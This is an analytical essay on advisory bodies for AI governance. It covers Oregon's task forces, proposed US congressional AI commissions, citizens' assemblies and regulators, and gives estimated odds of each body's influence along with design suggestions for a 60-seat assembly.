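Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 4153* (2024) gave its advisers a much smaller job. It set up a 14-member task force only to recommend definitions of AI terms for use in state laws, keeping as close as possible to federal ones. Three members represented business associations, two came from public universities and one represented consumer groups, but no seat was set aside for unions. Members outside the legislature were unpaid. The task force had to report by 1 December 2024, and the law abolished it on 1 January 2025.

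The narrow task made the advice easier to check than a broad call for trustworthy AI. But the task force ceased to exist within a month of the deadline, so it could not check whether legislators had used its definitions. In 2026, legislators proposed a standing AI commission in a bill that, as the House amended it in February, does not define artificial intelligence. A commission can work without a definition, so a law regulating companies would be a fairer test of whether the task force's definitions mattered.

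Other states have set similar time limits. Government Technology's *States Weigh Legislation to Establish, Preserve AI Oversight* describes a proposal in Alaska for a task force that would have reported by 31 January 2026 and dissolved two days later. Illinois's task force delivered its report on time, and a bill there would have given it a lasting place in state law. A West Virginia bill would have extended the state's task force until July 2027 and required annual reports. Some legislators evidently found these bodies useful enough to keep, although keeping one also lets them avoid deciding on its recommendations.

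Amendments weakened the advisory body proposed in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 4103* (2026). The original bill described a central resource to monitor the use of AI in the state and report on its long-term implications, but the amended version covers only AI that the state government uses. It also replaced the planned Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer with an official responsible for privacy and data protection as well as AI. The commission would have 10 voting members and six non-voting ones, meet at least every three months and report every year. The governor would appoint all the voting members, eight of them from names put forward by the legislature's leaders, and could dismiss any of them at will, including for a report that criticised the state's own systems.

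## What the record predicts for proposed AI assemblies

Members of Congress have proposed national AI commissions much like Oregon's, while academics and campaigners want citizens' assemblies, some of them global. Nearly all of these bodies would only advise. The history of the older councils and chambers supports a forecast for each kind. Any percentages in these forecasts are estimated by judgment rather than calculated, but they make the forecasts easier to prove wrong.

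### Commissions appointed by Congress and the president

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023), introduced by two Democrats and a Republican, would have created a 20-member commission to recommend a binding framework for regulating AI. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists no action after the House sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

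U.S. senators have since introduced two narrower bills, each sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican. The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, by Mark Warner and Mike Rounds, concerns jobs, training and taxes. The *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), by Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock, would set up a longer-lasting panel on the ethics of AI, robotics and biotechnology.

| Proposed body | Voting members | Who appoints them | Who must give it information | When it closes |
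|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission (2023) | 20 | President 8, party leaders in Congress 12 | Federal agencies | After its third report, about two years in |
| Economy of the Future Commission (March 2026) | 10 | Party leaders in Congress | Federal agencies, and anyone under subpoena | 120 days after its final report |
| Commission on Human Dignity (July 2026) | 17 | President 5, party leaders 8, senior committee members 4 | Federal agencies | 1 October 2032 |

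Both 2026 bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, though their sponsors can introduce them again.

The 2023 bill gave each party ten members, but its safeguard against companies would not have stopped them from filling every seat. Members needed a background in AI or computer science, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government, and no background could supply a majority. Ten engineers and ten executives from AI companies would have satisfied that rule, since neither group would be a majority of the 20 members. Nobody would have appointed such a panel, but a milder version was quite possible. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), the head of a trade association for technology companies praised the bill for "bringing the tech industry to the table".

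The Cruz–Warnock panel would lean towards the president instead. He appoints five members, and the other twelve split evenly between the parties, whichever controls Congress. If every appointer picks a political ally, the president's party gets 11 of the 17 seats. Julian Jonker, a business ethicist, warned in States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) that the panel could end up "fairly partisan" because one party now controls the whole government. But the president's party would get its 11 seats even if it lost both houses.

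In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a quicker option, a commission of congressional leaders, former officials, public interest groups, companies and independent experts that would report within six months. She points to two commissions that rethought American intelligence, one after the Cold War and one after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The September 11 commission led to a law. The post-Cold War commission advised the spy agencies in 1996 to turn towards threats such as terrorism, yet by Baird's own account the government in 2001 was still organised for a world that no longer existed. The earlier commission therefore can't have changed very much. The difference was probably the attacks, which made both parties want to act.

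A temporary commission therefore has a reasonable chance of shaping a law if Congress already wants one. The EU's expert group fits this pattern, because the Commission went on to draft a bill. So does Korea's tripartite commission, which did its best work in its first months, during a financial crisis. If an AI commission were set up in 2027, there is perhaps a one in three chance that Congress would enact one of its major recommendations within two years of the final report. This estimate excludes recommendations that were already in a bill, since enacting those would be weak evidence of the commission's influence. The odds would be better if Congress were closer to agreement. In September 2026 it had three rival AI bills and no timetable for voting on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), and Roll Call's *AI threats confront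 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a president opposed to regulation.

The party leaders who choose the members are the most likely to capture such a commission, followed by companies. Congress would have little reason to resent it, because it would dissolve automatically and may include legislators. Under the Warner–Rounds bill, four of the ten voting members would sit in Congress, so a few of the legislators voting on the commission's advice would have helped write it. That almost never happens with the EESC's opinions. The forecast of a commission's influence would be too low if one persuaded a president to sign a rule he had campaigned against, and too high if Congress passed a large AI law soon after a report and took nothing from it.

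The Cruz–Warnock panel will probably do worse than a temporary commission. It resembles France's and Italy's councils, which publish a great deal that nobody has to answer. Congress would authorise $2 million a year, enough for about ten staff at $200,000 each and nothing else, and the committees that oversee the panel would have to approve its hires. The panel has maybe a one in ten chance of changing a federal law or rule in a clearly traceable way before it closes in 2032. This forecast is firmer than the one for a temporary commission because more precedents support it. The forecast would be wrong if an administration dropped a plan it wanted because the panel objected.

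The bill's wording also settles some questions in advance. It requires the panel to defend human dignity and defines a person as "unique, embodied, and endowed with a rational and moral nature". Jonker notes that the focus on bioethics leaves out job losses and deepfakes. The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2026) welcomed the bill. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, also supports it but wants AI developers on the panel, because otherwise its members may not understand the technology. But the bill provides for hearings with technologists, so the panel could question developers without giving them votes.

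### Citizens' assemblies, national and global

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, sets out the most detailed plan for a global assembly. In the first of its three stages, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and AI models would combine the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. People would then debate the draft online, in real time. Finally, national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for violating.

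Her plan has discouraging precedents inside the companies. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 ordinary Americans, and in some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model. But the company wrote its new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, with a small internal team, a few outside experts and the model. OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public views. Landemore advised that programme and says it never came close to what the company's reach would allow. Companies seem to treat advice they don't need in much the same way governments do.

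Governments are no more likely to submit to a global assembly. When the Conference on the Future of Europe led to a request for treaty reform, national governments declined. Members chosen by lottery also have no organisation behind them, so a government that ignores them loses nobody's cooperation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary groups drawn by lot and too little on lasting publics that shape how people act together. Advocates are more hopeful. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* credits France's climate convention with getting more than 60 per cent of its proposals into policy, but that figure depends on whether weakened proposals count, as the rival scores for the convention showed.

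There is about a 5 per cent chance that a government or leading company will delay or cancel a particular AI system by 2030 because a citizens' assembly asked it to. An assembly has a much better chance, perhaps one in two, of getting its subject onto the agenda of an international meeting. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build such assemblies into international governance, has already sent its recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue. A place on the agenda would count only as agenda effectiveness, which an assembly's organisers could claim fairly easily.

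In Landemore's first stage, the companies hosting the deliberation would be the ones to capture it, because they would own the channel, run the models and know more than anyone else about the answers. She concedes much of this, and wants several models in dialogue and the UN as convener of the final assembly. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that a speaker asked whether deliberation commissioned by the organisations it should govern can ever be real oversight. The Belgian and EU panels, where organisers changed the speakers, suggest that it can be partial oversight at best.

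### An assembly as a witness between rivals

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a later essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026), gives a global assembly a different job. It argues that AI companies and their governments are in a "stag hunt". Hunters catch a stag if they all hold their places, but each is tempted to leave for a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Here the stag is a slower and safer pace of development, and the hare is the lead a company or country gains by racing.

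Suppose two companies each value a shared slowdown at 10, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. A company that races gets 6 whatever its rival does. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, so it should slow down when *p* is above 0.6. An assembly that both companies trusted could raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 without forcing either of them to slow down.

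This argument depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival who has slowed down is worth 12, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and a witness cannot change that. Landemore and Tang deny that the real situation is like this, and they may be right, but the companies' payoffs are not public. An assembly would also need a source of evidence that a company is keeping to the pace. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same pledge. The essay points out that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they use. An assembly could in principle appoint the evaluators, but then most of the reassurance would come from the evaluators rather than the assembly.

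No council or chamber in the older record has vouched for rival states to each other. The closest case is the Dutch council, but it represents employers and unions, which can bind their members, whereas citizens drawn by lot cannot bind anyone. This is probably the least certain of the forecasts, since the case it relies on differs in both respects.

### Bodies with a deciding vote

There appears to be no serious proposal for a legislative chamber on AI with its own seats and a vote or veto on bills. Some campaigners ask for binding powers in general terms. One Project's *How to Make AI*, for example, calls for citizens' assemblies with authority to set binding goals and constraints.

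*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026) comes closest to a worked-out plan. A council of 100 Americans, drawn by lot for two years and trained for three months, would choose three model constitutions, the documents that set out the values a company trains its AI to follow. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts, and Frazier expects that few would refuse.

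This council would have more influence than any other body proposed, because its decision would cost companies money without anyone having to be persuaded afterwards. Lobbyists could not pick its members, but whoever supplies the constitutions it considers could still capture it. AI companies, research organisations and petitions with 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions, and the government's AI testing centre would assess them and help to prepare the members' training. If three companies submitted their existing constitutions and the council chose those, they would have to change nothing. Hong Kong since 2021 shows how much power screening candidates gives, even when voters then choose freely among them. Frazier gives the testing centre no power to select constitutions, which is a safeguard. But the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and a hostile administration could still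 fill the training with its own views.

If Congress or the president created this council, the council would probably change at least one company's constitution, but the chance that either creates it by 2030 is under 5 per cent. The chance that a national legislature gives any AI assembly a veto it cannot override is lower, about 1 or 2 per cent. Elected politicians in Slovenia and Ireland cut such powers back, and Hong Kong's functional members got theirs from governments that found them useful. One legislature freely granting such a veto would refute this forecast.

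### Where AI may break the comparison

The older councils could tell ministers things they didn't know, because employers knew their costs and unions knew what their members would strike over. With AI, a few companies hold much of the knowledge. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) points out that the same firm trains a model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and sets the terms for using it. An assembly without company members might know little that a ministry doesn't, and one with them might come to depend on them, as the EU's expert group partly did. The forecasts are therefore, if anything, too optimistic.

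The gap matters less for questions about values. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which does not normally require diagnosing an urgent technical incident.

The more familiar objection is that these bodies are too slow. The EESC takes about four months to produce an opinion. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. At that rate, a four-month-old opinion is as outdated as an eight-month-old one was before. This delay would make advice about a particular model nearly useless, but it matters much less for advice about laws, because legislators are often slower than their advisers, as they were with the AI Act. Frazier suggests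 regulating what AI systems do instead of features such as their number of parameters, and advice about what systems do also stays useful for longer.

National AI assemblies outside the United States and China should do worse than the economic councils did. The Dutch council has influence partly because Dutch employers and unions keep negotiating with each other year after year, whereas a Dutch AI assembly would be trying to influence companies in California that could withhold a product instead of bargaining. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also lists "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which companies take advantage of differences between countries' rules, among AI's special problems. The EU is a partial exception, since few companies can ignore a market that size and its AI Office could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. An American assembly could reach the leading companies through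 American law, but it would face the argument that restraint helps China. Kornbluh reports that President Trump, while in China, said the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

AI tools would help advisory councils draft faster, but drafting is not the main cause of delay at the EESC, and lateness probably limits its influence less than going unread does. Ministers and their officials would have the tools too. An official who can get a decent summary of a policy's effects from a chatbot has less need of a council's expertise, which was one of the few things the council had to offer. She still can't get the consent of employers and unions from a chatbot, so bodies that bargain should lose less from AI than bodies that only inform.

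The AI tools an assembly uses may also introduce the views of the companies that made them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. An assembly that used such a model to summarise public comments would be relying on a company it was supposed to oversee. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

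### Why much of it should still hold

Proposed AI assemblies are likely to have the same problems with nomination, timing and political support as economic councils. A president's motives for choosing members and a bill's timetable don't depend on the subject, and a new government can drop its predecessor's advisers on AI as easily as those on wages. Existing AI bodies have already had these problems. The EU's expert group had trouble with nomination, its Advisory Forum with timing, and the American committee with political support. But these are only a few cases, and most come from the EU, whose officials have worked alongside an economic council since 1958 and may have copied its practices.

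Public alarm could make the forecasts too low. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. Few economic councils have dealt with a subject on which both the public and industry leaders asked for rules. But this pressure gives politicians a reason to pass a law and little reason to consult an assembly first. They could even create the assembly to postpone the law. A fair test will be whether the next Congress, if it regulates AI, waits for advice before it legislates.

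### A 60-seat assembly, one rule at a time

Suppose a government creates an AI assembly and picks all 60 members. Twenty come from companies that make or use AI, 20 from unions, consumer groups and civil rights organisations, and 20 from universities. Nobody has to respond to the assembly's advice, and only public agencies have to give it information. Members may hold any job or shares, and the law sets no date for reviewing the assembly. Judging by France's and Brazil's councils, it would publish a lot, ministers would quote what suited them, and the next government might close it.

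**Who nominates.** The existing formulas give very different results when scaled up to 60 seats.

| How members get their seats | Seats going to the governing side's choices |
|---|---|
| The government appoints everyone | 60 |
| The Cruz–Warnock formula | 39 |
| The Warner–Rounds formula, if one party leads both houses | 36 |
| Politicians vote, as for Ireland's panels in 2025 | 36 |
| The 2023 commission's formula | 30 |
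| A lottery | None |

As long as politicians choose the members, none of these brings the figure below half. If the unions, consumer groups, civil rights organisations and universities elected their own 40 members, the government would control at most the 20 company seats. There is strong precedent for such elections producing independent members. Hong Kong's professional voters repeatedly elected opponents of the government, and Bavaria's organisations kept their senate largely free of parties. The evidence that such an assembly would have influence is weak. Bavaria's senate had very little, and independence does not stop a government from ignoring an assembly.

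**A duty to reply.** Under the Warner–Rounds bill, four cabinet secretaries would each have to send Congress an assessment of the final report within 60 days. The commission would last 120 days after submitting its report, so members would have about 60 days to answer the secretaries. Oregon's task force had less time because it closed within a month. A similar rule for the assembly should make ministers, or at least their officials, read its advice. Ireland's senate provides moderate support for this, since ministers who must attend its debates do sometimes change their bills. But a reply does not guarantee agreement. The French government answered its climate convention in detail and still dropped about half the proposals.

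The rule would work best if ministers had to accept, change or reject each recommendation and give a reason. The assembly would also need to limit how many it makes. Ministers who received 200 a year would delegate the job and send back standard paragraphs, but with 15 they might have to consider each one themselves.

Access to company information might be the most important change for AI, and it has the least precedent, because members of the older councils mostly brought the relevant knowledge with them. The nearest model is the EU's scientific panel, which also has 60 members and can ask the Commission to demand company documents, but it has only a few months' record. The Warner–Rounds commission could issue subpoenas itself, but only if both co-chairs, one from each party, signed them.

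The fewer votes a request needs, the harder it is for company members to block it. If it needs a majority of 31, the 20 company members need ten allies to block it. If it needs 20 votes, as in the EU, half of the other 40 members can make a request over the companies' united opposition. Hong Kong's functional members blocked an inquiry with their separate majority, so a founder who gives an assembly powers of inquiry should avoid giving the deciding votes to the people under inquiry.

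**Limits on conflicts of interest.** The Warner–Rounds bill bars anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Read strictly, that might exclude a union official whose members could lose their jobs to AI. Members of an assembly built on functional representation are there because they have an interest, so a total ban would turn it into an expert panel. A narrower rule would suit the 60 seats better. It could allow, say, six members who work for or take money from AI developers, counted by who pays them rather than by profession, and ban such ties for the staff and for outside experts who help write opinions.

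Staff deserve the attention because industry can easily gain influence through them. The U.S. Senate's *Assuring Safe, Secure, Ethical, and Stable Systems for AI Act* (2023), a bill for a task force made up mostly of officials, would have let companies lend it employees for up to 18 months, the task force's full lifespan. Federal ethics rules would have applied to these employees, but their companies would still have paid them. Accounts of the EU's deleted red lines are fairly strong evidence that industry members can change what a body writes. There is little evidence that conflict rules prevent this, because the EU panel that has them is so new. Two academics also pressed for deletions in the expert group, and a rule about financial interests might not have covered them.

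The record strongly supports setting a date to review the division of seats. The fixed lists in Hong Kong and Ireland went out of date, and a 2026 list of AI interests might look odd by 2030. The record gives much less support to closing the body on a fixed schedule, as all of the American bills would do. If the assembly ends unless parliament votes to keep it, a busy or hostile majority can end it by doing nothing, and members may soften their advice as the vote approaches. If it continues until parliament votes to close it, it may survive for decades without a purpose, as Italy's council nearly did. An outside audit in the fourth year, followed by a compulsory vote on whether to keep the assembly, would prevent it from either closing or continuing by default. No council covered here has had exactly this arrangement, so it is untested.

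### Committees with technical staff

Legislative committees could provide some of what people want from an AI assembly. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported in November that Senate Democrats were debating how to quickly set up AI guardrails in the next Congress. A committee has an advantage over an advisory body because its members write amendments and vote on the bill, so advice from their own staff arrives on time and goes to people who asked for it. The money that Cruz and Warnock would spend on their panel could pay for such staff instead.

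Committee members are busy and follow their parties, and a majority can get rid of experts it dislikes. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it closed the office by ending its funding. A committee also needs the rest of the chamber to agree before anything becomes law. The weakest version is a group from one party. In December 2025 House Democrats formed a commission on AI and the innovation economy (Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) lists its members). The commission may help the party prepare bills, but it gives Republicans no reason to accept them.

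A well-staffed committee still seems more likely than any of the commissions to get good advice into a statute. But it is a worse choice for questions that politicians want to avoid, because they set its agenda.

### Regulators with legal powers

Unlike an adviser, a regulator can order a company to hand over records, fine it, or take a product off the market. It also works all year with full-time specialists, so it can respond to an incident in days. Baird wants a commission, but she says Congress should require embedded independent reviewers and government safety review without waiting for one. Citizens have reached similar conclusions. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* reports that Canada's citizens' assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital services regulator and an ombudsperson's office.

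Regulators can be captured too, which was the subject of George Stigler's work on American truck rules. An AI regulator would also hire from a few companies and perhaps lose staff to them later, and it can lose political support as fast as a council can. Kornbluh notes that the government's AI testing centre, which has no power to regulate, has changed its name twice and is still part of the Commerce Department. But a captured regulator keeps legal powers that a later government can use, while a captured advisory body has only its reputation to recover.

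An assembly could make a regulator better. Its members can ask awkward questions in public, and a formal alert like the EU panel's makes it harder for officials to ignore a warning. An assembly could also get employers and unions to agree on who bears the cost when AI replaces jobs, and help ensure that they keep the agreement, which neither a committee nor a regulator can do. That was the Dutch council's strength, and the older record suggests it is where an AI assembly has the best chance of succeeding. The Warner–Rounds commission would cover this subject, but the bill reserves no seat for an employer or a union.
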